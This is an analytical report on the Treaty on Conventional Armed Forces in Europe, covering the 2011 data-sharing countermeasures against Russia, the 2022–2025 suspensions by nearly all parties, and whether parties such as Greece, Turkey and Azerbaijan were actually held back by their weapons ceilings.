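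The American government called these steps countermeasures, which would end when Russia resumed meeting its treaty obligations. RIA Novosti's *UK halts military data sharing with Russia* (2011) quotes Europe minister David Lidington stating that condition to the British parliament. According to Army Technology, Nuland, by then the State Department's spokeswoman, told reporters that Washington was not giving up on "saving and modernising" the treaty. The allies also promised to keep telling Russia voluntarily about significant changes to their forces in Europe.

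### What the measure cost Russia

The Russian Foreign Ministry replied the next day that there was "nothing dramatic" in the decision. It said that under its own moratorium Russia did not inspect other states or claim their data, so the two sides were now in the same position (Russian MFA, 2011). It objected only to the timing, because the search for a new arrangement was still going on, but Russia itself had left the talks six months earlier.

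The ministry also named three other agreements that it thought provided enough transparency. Richter's *A Framework for Arms Control* (2021) describes what each offered.

| Agreement | What Russia could still learn about NATO forces |
|---|---|
| Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement among all OSCE states | Yearly data on forces in Europe and eight types of weapon; notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks; some inspections and visits |
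| Treaty on Open Skies | Photographs from flights over other members, sharp enough to tell a tank from other armoured vehicles; copies of images from other members' flights on request |
| Global Exchange of Military Information | Yearly data on large formations worldwide, including navies, in less detail |

Russia gave information under these agreements as well as receiving it. The State Department used Russia's Global Exchange data for January 2010 to determine that a considerable amount of Russian heavy equipment was in Abkhazia and South Ossetia. But none of the agreements matched the CFE Treaty's detail on individual units or its schedule of inspections, and none set ceilings on weapons. They also became less useful over time. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, and in January 2022 Russia told the OSCE states that it would not supply its Vienna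 Document data.

Russia thus lost some detail about the armies of NATO countries, which it had kept receiving for four years after it stopped supplying its own. John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research group, has suggested that Russia went on receiving the other parties' reports until the treaty's final collapse. The notes of 2011 contradict this for the NATO members, so it could be true only of the few parties that never cut Russia off.

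Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group and could still block any decision there about its own conduct. Its representatives attended for more than seven years after the suspension and left voluntarily in March 2015. The Russian arms control envoy in Vienna, Alexander Mazur, said that Western delegations had used the meetings for "ritualistic and pointless pleas" that Russia resume compliance. Russia then asked Belarus to represent it in the group, and formally remained a party to the treaty.

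### Whether the data still reached Moscow

A selective suspension keeps information from the violator only if the other parties that receive it don't pass it on. Belarus received the same data as the other recipients and could send inspectors to NATO countries. It was also Russia's closest ally, and after March 2015 it represented Russia in the treaty's forum.

The clearest official expression of concern came only in 2024, in a Polish government bill before the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The bill described sending treaty data to Russia's military allies, or admitting their inspectors, as a threat to national security. It named Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which belong with Russia to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, but did not allege that any of them had passed information on. *Belarus Suspends CFE Treaty* (2024), from Belarus in Focus, went further. It suggests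 that Belarus suspended the treaty only towards Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023 because it still hoped to collect other Western countries' data for Russia. It presents this as an inference from the timing and offers no evidence of a transfer.

Both statements also date from after the invasion of Ukraine, for which Belarus had lent its territory. In 2011 the allies promised to keep meeting their treaty obligations to every party except Russia, including Belarus. Either they did not expect leaks or they thought the damage would be small. The risk was clear, but it is unknown whether Belarus leaked anything.

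### Inspections among the remaining parties

The State Department's 2011 report counts the inspections that the United States and its allies carried out in four former Soviet states between January and November 2010. The count gives some idea of how much checking continued without Russia.

| Inspected state | Inspections by the United States | Inspections by other NATO members |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0 | 5 |
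| Azerbaijan | 1 | 3 |
| Belarus | 0 | 10, of which 5 paid |
| Ukraine | 6, of which 4 paid | 20, of which 4 paid and 5 under separate bilateral agreements |
| Russia | 12 requested, all refused | 19 requested, all refused |

A "paid" inspection was one that a state allowed beyond the number it had to accept, with the visitors covering the cost. NATO members paid for thirteen, which suggests that they found the visits useful. More than half of the 45 inspections took place in Ukraine. These figures exclude visits in the other direction and visits to Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova.

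The evidence is thinner for the years after 2011. Watson (2020) cites more than 5,000 on-site inspections, but that total covers the whole life of the treaty, so it cannot show whether the remaining parties inspected one another more or less often after they cut Russia off. Schmidt reported in 2017 that many European governments had shrunk their arms control departments, some drastically, and that experienced officials were retiring without enough successors. That would have made it harder to inspect as often as before.

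Belarus later complained that the system had broken down earlier than Western governments admitted. Valery Revenko, a defence ministry official, told a state broadcaster that many EU countries had refused Belarusian inspectors since 2020 and had used the Covid pandemic as an excuse to build up their forces. The pandemic alone could also explain the refusals. Revenko's other claim, that nearly all NATO countries had ignored parts of the treaty since 2022, fits better with other sources.

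### The case for patience and the case against

Because the other parties carried out the treaty in full, Russia could return just by sending its data and admitting inspectors again, without anyone having to negotiate a new treaty first. The policy also had few drawbacks at the time. Schmidt recalls that many Western governments no longer saw a mutual threat: Germany was planning to supply Russia with a modern combat training centre, France with helicopter carriers, and the United States was preparing to cut its forces in Europe.

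The treaty also continued to provide information about the other parties. In January 2010, Azerbaijan reported that it exceeded its treaty limits by more than 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces. Armenia and the European Union were able to raise the issue of its arms purchases at the OSCE, but Azerbaijan answered that it was entitled to prepare its own defence and kept buying.

Critics thought Russia had got away with too much. The State Department itself held every violation should be challenged, because governments might otherwise conclude that such obligations "may be disregarded at will". The Eurasia Daily Monitor complained that NATO had taken four years to acknowledge what Russia had done, and that its countermeasures did nothing about the Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. Richter argued in 2016 that the treaty no longer suited Europe politically or militarily, because it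 was still built around two blocs.

The complaint about delay is the stronger one. The allies could have withheld their data in December 2007 and still offered the parallel actions package, giving Russia one more reason to accept it. The benefit of a heavier penalty is less clear. The next step was to abandon the ceilings, which would have worried Moscow only if NATO members had wanted to exceed them. It would also have freed Azerbaijan and Armenia, which were close to war with each other, from their limits.

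Neither approach brought Russia back. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in November 2014 that the treaty was dead and that there would be "no return". Germany tried to restart conventional arms control in 2016, and 21 European states eventually backed the initiative, but Schmidt judged that neither the United States nor Russia was interested in negotiating.

The Carnegie Council paper warned in 2011 that Russia's failure to meet its obligations would eventually lead other parties to reconsider their own membership. For more than a decade, none left. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine stopped implementing the treaty altogether. That August, according to Belarusian lawmakers, the Czech Republic told Belarus that it would no longer meet its treaty obligations towards Belarus.

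## How nearly every party came to suspend the treaty, 2022–2026

From 2011, the remaining parties suspended the CFE Treaty towards Russia but kept observing it among themselves. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 undermined this arrangement, though it lasted another twenty months. The parties then suspended the treaty among themselves too, one after another. By December 2025 only Armenia and Azerbaijan had neither suspended it nor announced that they would.

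### Ukraine, the Czech Republic, Poland and Belarus

Ukraine stopped implementing the treaty first, without notifying the depositary. According to the German government's annual arms control report to parliament, the *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), Ukraine relied on force majeure, which excuses a state when events beyond its control have left it unable to perform. A country under invasion can hardly receive foreign inspectors or tell other governments where its tank brigades are. The excuse fits the treaty's ceilings less well, because limiting its tanks in wartime was dangerous for Ukraine but not impossible. Force majeure also leaves the treaty in force, so in theory Ukraine's duties would resume when the emergency ended.

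The next breaks concerned Belarus. The Czech Republic acted in August 2022, and in March 2023 Poland stopped performing parts of the treaty towards Belarus. Graef cites the Polish government's request, which listed ten provisions, including those on exchanging information and accepting inspections, but not the main ceilings. Poland was thus treating Belarus much as the allies had treated Russia in 2011, but for a different reason. The allies had acted after Russia stopped performing the treaty, whereas Poland objected that Belarus had taken part in the invasion.

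Belarus responded in October 2023 by suspending the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic. Poland objected on 28 November, three weeks after announcing that it would suspend the whole treaty towards every other party. Poland may have objected only to avoid conceding that it had given Belarus grounds to suspend it.

### Russia's withdrawal

Russia had not been implementing the treaty for more than fifteen years when it decided to leave. On 10 May 2023 President Putin put Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov in charge of taking the decision through parliament. The State Duma approved it unanimously on 16 May, the upper house approved it on 24 May, and Putin signed the law on 29 May. Russia notified the other parties on 9 June, giving the 150 days' notice that the withdrawal clause required.

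Russia listed the "extraordinary events" that the clause required. It repeated two complaints from 2007, that NATO had enlarged without any change in the treaty's groups and that the allies had not ratified the Adapted Treaty. It also objected to transfers of weapons, presumably to Ukraine. Russia called Finland's entry into NATO, with Sweden expected to follow, the "last straw". Neither country was a party, so the treaty did not limit what they or their new allies might station there, and Finland has a long border with Russia. This was a real gap in the treaty, but Finland had applied to NATO only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

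The parties met on 29 June, as the treaty required after a notice of withdrawal. Ryabkov told them that Russia would not change its mind, and that if the treaty later stopped being in force, the United States and its allies would be to blame.

Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023. It changed little for the Russian army, but it ended the dispute over whether the treaty still bound Russia. Nobody lodged an objection with the depositary, and the United States and Italy both described the withdrawal as consistent with a general right under the treaty.

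### The suspensions and their dates

On the same day, NATO announced that its members that were party to the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". These allies had kept the treaty for nearly sixteen years while Russia did not, and they now said that doing so would be "unsustainable".

The decision was collective, but each state had to carry it out itself. The table follows the depositary's record, which contains notes from 26 of the 29 remaining parties. The date of effect is approximate for states that counted their notice period from the day the depositary received their note.

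| Party | Note dated | In effect from | Notice | Ground given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, towards Poland and the Czech Republic | 30 Oct 2023 | Already in effect | None | Article 60 (breach) |
| Bulgaria | 6 Nov 2023 | 7 Nov 2023 | 1 day | Changed context; "special urgency" |
| Czech Republic | 7 Nov 2023 | No date given | None | NATO statement; international law |
| Luxembourg | 7 Nov 2023 | No date given | None | Changed circumstances |
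| France | 7 Nov 2023 | 7 Dec 2023 | 30 days | Loss of balance and reciprocity |
| Netherlands | 7 Nov 2023 | 7 Dec 2023 | 30 days | Changed circumstances |
| United Kingdom | 7 Nov 2023 | 7 Dec 2023 | 30 days | Changed circumstances |
| United States | 7 Nov 2023 | 7 Dec 2023 | 30 days | Changed circumstances |
| Belgium | 7 Nov 2023 | 7 Feb 2024 | 3 months | Changed circumstances |
| Canada | 7 Nov 2023 | 7 Feb 2024 | 3 months | Changed conditions after Russia's exit |
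| Denmark | 7 Nov 2023 | Early April 2024 | 150 days | Extraordinary events; changed circumstances |
| Greece | 9 Nov 2023 | No date given | None | NATO statement; international law |
| Germany | 10 Nov 2023 | 8 April 2024 | 150 days | Extraordinary events; changed basis |
| Romania | 14 Nov 2023 | 14 Dec 2023 | 30 days | Changed circumstances |
| Iceland | 15 Nov 2023 | Mid-April 2024 | 150 days | Extraordinary events; changed circumstances |
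| Georgia | 22 Nov 2023 | No date given | None | None |
| Norway | 23 Nov 2023 | Late Feb 2024 | 90 days | Changed circumstances |
| Portugal | 24 Nov 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 3 months | Changed circumstances |
| Italy | 28 Nov 2023 | 7 Dec 2023 | 9 days | Changed circumstances |
| Slovakia | 12 Dec 2023 | No date given | None | Changed circumstances |
| Turkey | 9 April 2024 | 8 April 2024 | None | NATO statement |
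| Hungary | 30 April 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Vienna Convention, no article named |
| Moldova | 4 June 2024 | Early Nov 2024 | 150 days | Changed circumstances |
| Poland | 4 June 2024 | 23 May 2024 | None | Changed circumstances |
| Belarus, towards all | 12 June 2024 | Already in effect | None | Article 60 (breach) |
| Spain | 1 July 2024 | Early Oct 2024 | 3 months | Changed circumstances |
| Kazakhstan | 2 Dec 2025 | No date given | None | None |

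The Vienna Convention calls for three months' notice unless the case is especially urgent, and nine of the 26 parties gave about that long or longer. Four of them, Denmark, Germany, Iceland and Moldova, gave 150 days, the period in the treaty's withdrawal clause. Five other parties gave 30 days. The United States and the Netherlands said suspension was urgent, while Britain, France and Romania gave no reason for the short notice. The claim of urgency is not very convincing, because Russia had announced its exit five months earlier. The allies could have given notice in August and suspended on the day Russia left.

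Some of the paperwork was careless. Poland and Turkey notified the depositary after their suspensions had begun. Hungary gave two start dates in the same sentence, the date of its note and three months after that date. The depositary circulated Italy's note seven weeks after Italy's suspension began, according to the depositary's list of notifications. None of this led to a dispute, and no party formally objected to any of the suspensions that applied to all parties.

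### Changed circumstances instead of breach

Sixteen of the 26 parties relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, in those words or close to them. Only Belarus relied on a breach. Britain and Turkey had reserved the right to do so when Russia suspended the treaty, but by November 2023 Russia was no longer a party, and the allies had carried on with the treaty for almost sixteen years after the breach they would have had to invoke. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lose the right to rely on a breach if its conduct shows that it has accepted that the treaty continues. The same rule applies to changed circumstances, but the invasion and Russia's exit were recent, so the allies were less likely to have lost the right to rely on them.

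Because the treaty had an exit clause, it was hard to call a withdrawal unforeseen. The United States and Italy therefore cited the war as well as Russia's withdrawal, arguing that the signatories had not foreseen a full-scale invasion of one party by another. Norway and Portugal treated the withdrawal alone as the fundamental change, which is a weaker argument.

The American argument also has a weakness. In the same note, the United States described the invasion as exactly the kind of war that the treaty "was designed to prevent". States that design a treaty to prevent a large war in Europe have presumably considered that one might happen. The better reply is that they did not foresee such a war happening while the treaty was in force, after the confrontation between the two alliances had ended. No court has considered either argument.

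### Why the selective suspension ended

The measures of 2011 were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but after 7 November 2023 it had no obligations under the treaty. The allies no longer needed a legal excuse for withholding data from Moscow, which no longer had a right to it. They also could no longer offer to resume sharing data in return for Russian compliance. The remaining question was whether the 29 other states, 22 of them NATO members, wanted to keep limiting their forces for one another's sake.

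Most of them answered that Russia had been an essential party. The United States wrote that it would have been "inconceivable" for the signatories to accept limits on their own forces without similar limits on Russia's. Denmark and Iceland called Russian participation an essential basis of the treaty. France pointed out that Russia held a large share of the weapons and that its territory made up a significant part of the treaty area. Germany said its remaining duties had become "to a large extent unilateral obligations" and had lost "their most substantial reward".

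Taken literally, Germany's phrase is wrong, because 28 other states still owed Germany the same duties. But Germany had accepted limits on its own army in return for limits on Russia's, and it did not need limits on Danish or Italian tanks.

Russia's importance to the treaty does not by itself explain the timing, because Russia had been just as important in December 2007, when its suspension took effect. The allies then kept the treaty going for almost sixteen years, partly because they hoped Russia would return. Graef writes that the war left no doubt that it would not. Even so, the allies waited twenty months after the invasion before suspending the treaty towards everyone. Neither Russia's non-performance nor its war had been enough on its own, and its formal withdrawal gave the allies a clear legal occasion to suspend and a date on which to act together. Most of them cited the withdrawal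 and the war together, so it is unclear from their notes how much each mattered.

Belarus had still been promising to perform the treaty towards most of the allies. Once their own suspensions took effect, they no longer had the right to receive Belarusian data, inspect Belarusian forces or enforce Belarus's arms ceilings. They did not mention this loss in their notes, but they probably thought it acceptable given their worries about Belarusian inspectors and about data reaching Moscow.

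### How the limits could hinder joint defence

The White House also gave a military reason, saying that suspension would strengthen NATO's defence by removing "restrictions that impact planning, deployments, and exercises", which no longer bound Russia. It gave no examples, but the treaty's rules suggest several.

The treaty required 42 days' notice before taking tanks out of storage, which is a long time when an ally under threat needs reinforcement. The treaty also made reinforcement hard to keep secret. If an allied brigade in Poland had received enough extra tanks to require a notification, Minsk would have received the report too.

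The old groups also caused difficulty in the south-east, because Romania and Bulgaria were still in the Eastern one. If the United States or France had sent active tank units to Romania, those tanks would have counted against the Western group's flank ceiling, which Greece, Norway and Turkey were entitled to fill by themselves. Romania could not lend its allies an unused part of its own allowance, because that allowance belonged to the Eastern group.

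The allies could not solve this by waiving the limits among themselves, because they were also bound by them to Belarus, Kazakhstan and the other parties outside NATO. Still, the White House did not name any deployment that the treaty had prevented, and NATO had kept a multinational battlegroup in Poland since 2017 while the treaty was in operation. The restrictions would have mattered most in a crisis, when the allies would want to move large forces east quickly and unannounced.

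### Turkey and Poland

All the NATO members in the treaty suspended it, but they disagreed on whether it had a future. Turkey was the most attached to it. In its *Press Release Regarding the Russian Federation's Decision to Withdraw* (2023), the Turkish Foreign Ministry called the suspension "in essence, reversible". It said that the treaty's foundations, including its numerical limits and flank regime, were still needed and that any modernised system "can only be built on this basis". Turkey repeated this almost word for word when it notified the depositary five months later.

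Turkey had its own reasons for valuing the flank limits, which applied to Russian forces in the Caucasus, near Turkey's borders, and also covered Greece.

Poland took nearly the opposite view. On 7 November 2023 it declared that it was suspending the treaty "indefinitely and in its entirety" and did not rule out denouncing it, which would end its membership for good. Poland borders Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, and it was rearming quickly. It has not denounced the treaty, and Russia remains the only party to have withdrawn.

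Most of the others stood somewhere between the two. The United States, Italy, France, Iceland and Spain all said they had chosen suspension to keep open the possibility of implementing the treaty again. The German Federal Foreign Office wrote in December 2025 that the treaty could in principle come back into use if Russia substantially changed its conduct. The allies can end their own suspensions at any time, but they gave Russia's absence as the reason for suspending. Russia is no longer a party, and the 1990 treaty has no clause for admitting new members, so bringing Russia back would require a new agreement.

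### The parties outside NATO

Georgia suspended the treaty two weeks after NATO's statement and gave the depositary no reasons. Moldova followed in June 2024, citing changed circumstances and giving the full 150 days' notice.

President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus sent parliament a bill for general suspension in spring 2024. ABC News' *Belarus' parliament votes to leave Europe's conventional forces treaty* reports that lawmakers approved it unanimously and that the law could open the way for Belarus to expand its military. Despite the headline, Belarus suspended the treaty rather than leaving it. The Kyiv Independent's *Lukashenko suspends Belarus's involvement in Conventional Armed Forces treaty* dates the law's official registration to 29 May. Belarus again invoked Article 60 in its note of 12 June but did not say who had breached the treaty or how. By then every NATO party except Spain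 had given notice of its own suspension, and Belarus may have had those suspensions in mind.

Kazakhstan, another of Russia's treaty allies, kept participating for two years after Russia's exit. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's decree suspending its participation appeared on 21 November 2025, according to *Kazakhstan suspends its participation in Europe's conventional arms treaty* (2025) by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World. Kazakhstan informed the depositary on 2 December and gave no grounds.

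Ukraine's position is less clear. Frolova's *Ukraine Withdraws From CFE Arms Treaty Amid Shift in Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian Foreign Ministry announced the move on 28 July 2025, but the article describes a suspension, despite its title. *Ukraine Begins Process to Exit CFE Treaty*, from the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, says that Ukraine had "initiated" the suspension. The ministry presented it as the next step after Ukraine suspended the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and as part of an effort to lift legal restrictions from a time when Kyiv relied on diplomacy to settle conflicts.

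Suspension would give Ukraine a firmer basis for exceeding its ceilings than force majeure does, and that basis would not lapse when the fighting stops. Ukraine has announced a suspension but, as far as the depositary's record shows, has not completed it. The depositary numbers its notifications by year, and Kazakhstan's note, circulated on 8 December 2025, is the first for 2025 and the latest on the list, so no Ukrainian notification has been listed since the start of 2025.

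That leaves Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have neither suspended the treaty nor said that they will. Formally, they must still observe its ceilings toward each other and Ukraine, but toward almost no one else. They are the two parties that have fought each other most often since the treaty entered into force. It is unclear whether either still sends the other its data. According to the German government's report for 2024, their conflict had led both to apply even the Vienna Document only in part.

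### What some states kept by choice

Several NATO members said in 2023 that they would continue parts of the treaty with like-minded partners and would carry out inspections outside it to keep their staff in practice. Germany has announced the most extensive plans. In December 2025 its Federal Foreign Office wrote that the government intended to keep to its national ceilings for the weapons the treaty had limited. It also offered to continue some verification with interested European countries, and said the armed forces were keeping the staff and skills needed to do so.

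The pledge on ceilings is a statement of intent, which Germany can drop without notice. No other state has a right to inspect German bases to check compliance. The pledge is useful to Germany's neighbours mostly as information about German plans. Offers to exchange data voluntarily had not led to a common scheme by the time of the German government's report for 2024, which described the talks among like-minded states as unfinished.

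Inspections continued, and the same report lists five by German teams in 2024. Germany carried out its last inspection under the treaty in Moldova from 3 to 5 April, before either country had suspended it. Germany's suspension began on 8 April. The other four inspections, in Romania, Britain, Italy and France, served to preserve skills. Foreign teams made six visits to sites in Germany that year. One was by a South Korean team that the United States was training at an American site, although South Korea had never been a party to the treaty.

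The German government's next report, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*, no longer has a chapter on the treaty, but an annex shows that the visits continued. In 2025, German teams inspected sites in Romania, the Czech Republic, Britain and Norway. Germany also received five inspections and took part in three led by others. All of these inspections took place under bilateral agreements for maintaining verification skills and involved only NATO members.

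These visits replace only a small part of what the treaty did. The inspectors are checking friendly armies that have no limits to break, so the visits provide little reassurance about anyone's intentions. They are still useful because a future agreement would need people who know how to count tanks at a foreign base and compare the result with a declaration.

Germany now depends on the Vienna Document for information about states outside NATO, and arranged evaluation visits to Kazakhstan and Moldova under it in 2025. That system is also shrinking. Under the related Global Exchange of Military Information, 51 of the 57 OSCE states sent their yearly data in 2024 and 44 did so in 2025, with Russia sending none in either year.

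More ambitious talks have not started. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report of November 2026, says European diplomats were willing to discuss reviving conflict-prevention mechanisms with Moscow, including limits on where missiles may be deployed. In early December, Yulia Zhdanova, who heads Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, rejected negotiations on conventional weapons. Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) reports that she called such talks with the West unworkable unless they addressed the root causes of the current security crisis.

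## Whether the remaining parties limited their forces

Almost all of the remaining parties stayed under their ceilings while they kept the CFE Treaty going among themselves. But a state may be under its ceiling simply because it never wanted more weapons, in which case it gives up nothing by complying, and its neighbours gain little they would not have had anyway. This affects what Russia gained after 2007, because a state that ignores the limits benefits from other states' compliance only if they would otherwise have had more weapons.

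### Compliance, spare room and restraint

Suppose a treaty allows two states 1,000 tanks each. State A has 400 because its parliament will not pay for more. State B has 990, wants 1,300, and scraps an old tank whenever it buys a new one. Inspectors would find both states in compliance, but only State B is limiting its forces because of the treaty. Without it, State B would have 310 more tanks.

Governments seldom publish how many tanks they would have bought without a treaty limit, so the evidence is mostly indirect. A state held back by a ceiling should stay just below it for years and expand its forces once the ceiling is gone. It may also try to get around the limit by relabelling vehicles or keeping them outside the treaty area, which it would have no reason to do if the limit did not constrain it. The strongest evidence would be a record of a government cancelling or shrinking an order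 because of the treaty.

Large unused allowances and cuts much deeper than the treaty required suggest that something other than the treaty limited the parties' forces. So does similar behaviour by a state that no longer considers itself bound.

### What NATO members held

The parties sent each other their figures every December, and Britain published them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Formations, Vessels, Aircraft and Vehicles of the Armed Forces* (2011) lists each state's holdings and ceilings on 1 January 2011, three years after Russia's suspension. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Entitlements, Holdings and Proposed National Ceilings (NCs)* (2000) gives totals for January 1999, covering the sixteen older NATO members and the three that joined that March. Adding up the 2011 figures for the same nineteen states allows a comparison over twelve years, during which their combined ceilings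 hardly changed.

| Category | Combined ceiling | Held in 1999 | Share | Held in 2011 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 22,664 | 16,540 | 73% | 9,933 | 44% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 35,039 | 25,185 | 72% | 20,104 | 57% |
| Artillery | 21,503 | 16,403 | 76% | 10,694 | 50% |
| Combat aircraft | 7,532 | 4,587 | 61% | 3,442 | 46% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,288 | 1,367 | 60% | 1,028 | 45% |

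The nineteen were well under their ceilings in 1999 and then cut another 6,600 tanks, though the treaty did not require it. By 2011 they were well below even the lower national ceilings they had proposed for the Adapted Treaty, which totalled 19,096 tanks. With Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia included, the 2011 shares are similar, at between 43 and 57 per cent.

Russia complained in 2007 that NATO's enlargement had broken the Western group's ceilings, but the figures confirm that the excess existed only on paper. In 2011 all the NATO members in the treaty, including the six from the Eastern group, had 11,624 tanks between them, while the Western group alone was allowed 20,000. They were also under the group's limits in the other four categories.

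The treaty's hardest obligations came long before 2007. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, declared holdings fell by 64,854 items between July 1992 and November 1995, including 27,372 on the NATO side, and both groups finished below every ceiling. After 2007, the remaining parties only had to refrain from rebuilding forces that most of them no longer wanted.

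### Differences between countries

The averages hide a wide spread. These are the shares of their ceilings that eight NATO members and Russia were using in January 2011.

| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 14% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Germany | 26% | 62% | 30% | 33% | 55% |
| United Kingdom | 33% | 43% | 48% | 46% | 53% |
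| Poland | 52% | 69% | 65% | 26% | 65% |
| France | 59% | 72% | 52% | 53% | 68% |
| Italy | 87% | 93% | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Turkey | 91% | 81% | 92% | 45% | 19% |
| Greece | 93% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 46% |
| Russia | 58% | 68% | 73% | 45% | 43% |

The Russian row uses national totals that Moscow volunteered in December 2010, which inspectors could not check. If they are roughly right, Russia was also far below its ceilings three years after it had stopped recognising them, by margins similar to those of the NATO states, which were still bound by theirs. Budgets and the end of the Cold War explain the low levels on both sides better than the treaty does.

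According to the U.S. Department of State, Russia's last declarations, in 2007, still showed it above most of the location limits then in force for the flank region. The department also accused Russia of passing off armoured vehicles as ambulances and of misreporting some infantry fighting vehicles as exempt "look-alikes", vehicles that resemble the limited types but cannot carry a squad or a heavy gun. Such relabelling suggests that some limits did constrain Russia. Dunay (2017), in *Arms Control Arrangements under the Aegis of the OSCE*, also judged that compliance with Europe's arms control rules was incomplete and that some activities showed an intention to cheat.

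The United States made no such accusations against NATO members and certified all of them as compliant for 2010. A government judging its own allies is not neutral, but these states used half their allowance, so there is little reason to suspect them of cheating.

Britain's tank holdings in the treaty area fell from 392 in January 2007 to 337 in 2011, against a ceiling of 1,015. The 2011 figure included 23 obsolete Chieftains and Centurions used as training aids, museum pieces or gate guards. By 2014 the total was 31 per cent below its 2007 level (UK Ministry of Defence, 2014), or roughly 270. The number of combat aircraft was already falling before Russia's suspension, from 503 in 2005 to 471 in 2007, and by 2017 it was 46 per cent below its 2007 level.

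After Russia seized Crimea, the United States sent extra tanks to Europe to reinforce NATO. The UK Ministry of Defence (2015) reports that the declared American total rose from 9 to 61 in a year, under 2 per cent of the ceiling of 4,006. If the treaty had been holding back the American army in Europe, such a crisis should have brought the total somewhere near the limit.

Public totals for all the parties become scarce after 2017, when the UK Ministry of Defence proposed to end its series and asked for users' views. The ministry's *External Consultation on the Cessation of Vehicles & Aircraft Holdings* (2017) records that nobody replied, and the series ended. NATO's holdings for 2021 or later are therefore much harder to compare with the ceilings. The figures up to 2017 show that most of the alliance gave up little to stay under the ceilings. Of the eight members in the table above, only Italy,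 Turkey and Greece were using more than three-quarters of any ceiling in 2011.

A few states with small allowances had nearly reached them. Portugal had 424 armoured combat vehicles against a limit of 430, and Moldova had 208 against 210. These ceilings may have stopped both countries from taking more vehicles. The negotiators may also have set the limits to match what each state had or was about to receive, which would leave the same narrow gap without either country holding back.

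### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey are NATO allies but also rivals, with long-standing disputes over the Aegean and Cyprus. In 2011 they held 4,163 tanks between them, more than Britain, France, Germany and Italy combined. If any allies were limiting their forces because of the treaty, these two were the most likely.

The figures for Greece and Turkey do look like those of states pressing against a limit. Greece was at about 90 per cent of its ceilings for tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, and Turkey was at just over 90 per cent for tanks and artillery. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, Turkey was one of the states whose forces increased during the reduction period, because its ceiling was higher than its holdings and it could fill the gap with purchases or surplus equipment from allies. Its artillery then stayed near the ceiling of 3,523 pieces, with 3,239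 in 2011 and 3,208 in 2016.

There are two reasons to doubt that the ceiling limited Turkey's artillery. A total that stays flat just under a ceiling may mean that the ceiling stopped the growth, or that the army had as many guns as its units called for. Turkey then cut its declared artillery to 2,807 within a single year, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017). A government that wanted every gun it was allowed is unlikely to have dropped to 80 per cent of its limit.

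The other reason is that south-eastern Turkey lies outside the treaty area, so equipment there does not count. Greece has no such exempt territory. Turkey may have scrapped some of the 400 missing guns and moved others to the south-east, and the published total would be the same either way.

Even so, the line gave Greece some protection. Tanks kept in the south-east were far from the Aegean, and Turkey would have exceeded its ceiling if it had moved many of them west permanently.

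This is the most plausible case of restraint inside NATO, but it remains a guess, because neither government is known to have given up an order because of the treaty. Both countries have now suspended the treaty, so the coming years should provide a better test. If the ceilings were restraining them, their tank and artillery totals should rise above the old limits, especially if one sees the other start to build.

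### Armenia and Azerbaijan

Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan, in the early 1990s and remained close to war afterwards. The treaty gave them identical ceilings: 220 tanks, 220 armoured combat vehicles, 285 artillery pieces, 100 combat aircraft and 50 attack helicopters each. The treaty was meant to provide equal limits for hostile neighbours like these, but keeping to them would have required Azerbaijan, the richer of the two, to forgo a considerable military advantage.

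Azerbaijan exceeded its treaty limits from November 1995 to the start of 2000, and again from January 2007, according to the U.S. Department of State. The second period began almost a year before Russia's suspension took effect, so Russia's example cannot have started it. Azerbaijan's oil income was growing fast by then, which is a simpler explanation.

Azerbaijan's declarations show how the excess grew. The figures for the first two years come from a December 2008 US diplomatic cable posted on the New Zealand news site Scoop, the 2010 figures from the State Department, and the 2011 figures from the British tables.

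| Position on 1 January | Tanks over the limit | Artillery over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 99 | not given |
| 2009 | 161 | 119 |
| 2010 | over 160 | about 140 |
| 2011 | 161 | 184 |

By January 2018, Azerbaijan was reporting 1,135 items above its limits and had no plans to reduce them, according to the University of Southern California (USC Dornsife, 2020). Its five ceilings totaled only 875 items, so the excess alone was larger than its entire allowance. The U.S. Department of State's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) found that Azerbaijan was still over its limits in 2019.

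Azerbaijan did all this while remaining a party and professing full support for the treaty. Its Ministry of Defence states that it takes part in the yearly exchange of information and receives inspections. But Azerbaijan had also unilaterally stopped sending certain notifications, arguing that it could not carry out some duties while part of its territory was under foreign occupation. Other governments responded to its disregard for the ceilings only by complaining at occasional meetings in Vienna.

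Armenia's case is harder to judge. It declared 110 tanks in 2011, half its allowance, and was under its other ceilings. But it did not declare the equipment of the Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, and the State Department suspected that it had never reported some weapons received from Russia. In 2019 the United States found that Armenia exceeded the limit on infantry fighting vehicles, a smaller limit within the armoured vehicle ceiling. So Armenia's declared figures suggest restraint, but a good part of its army's strength may have been undeclared.

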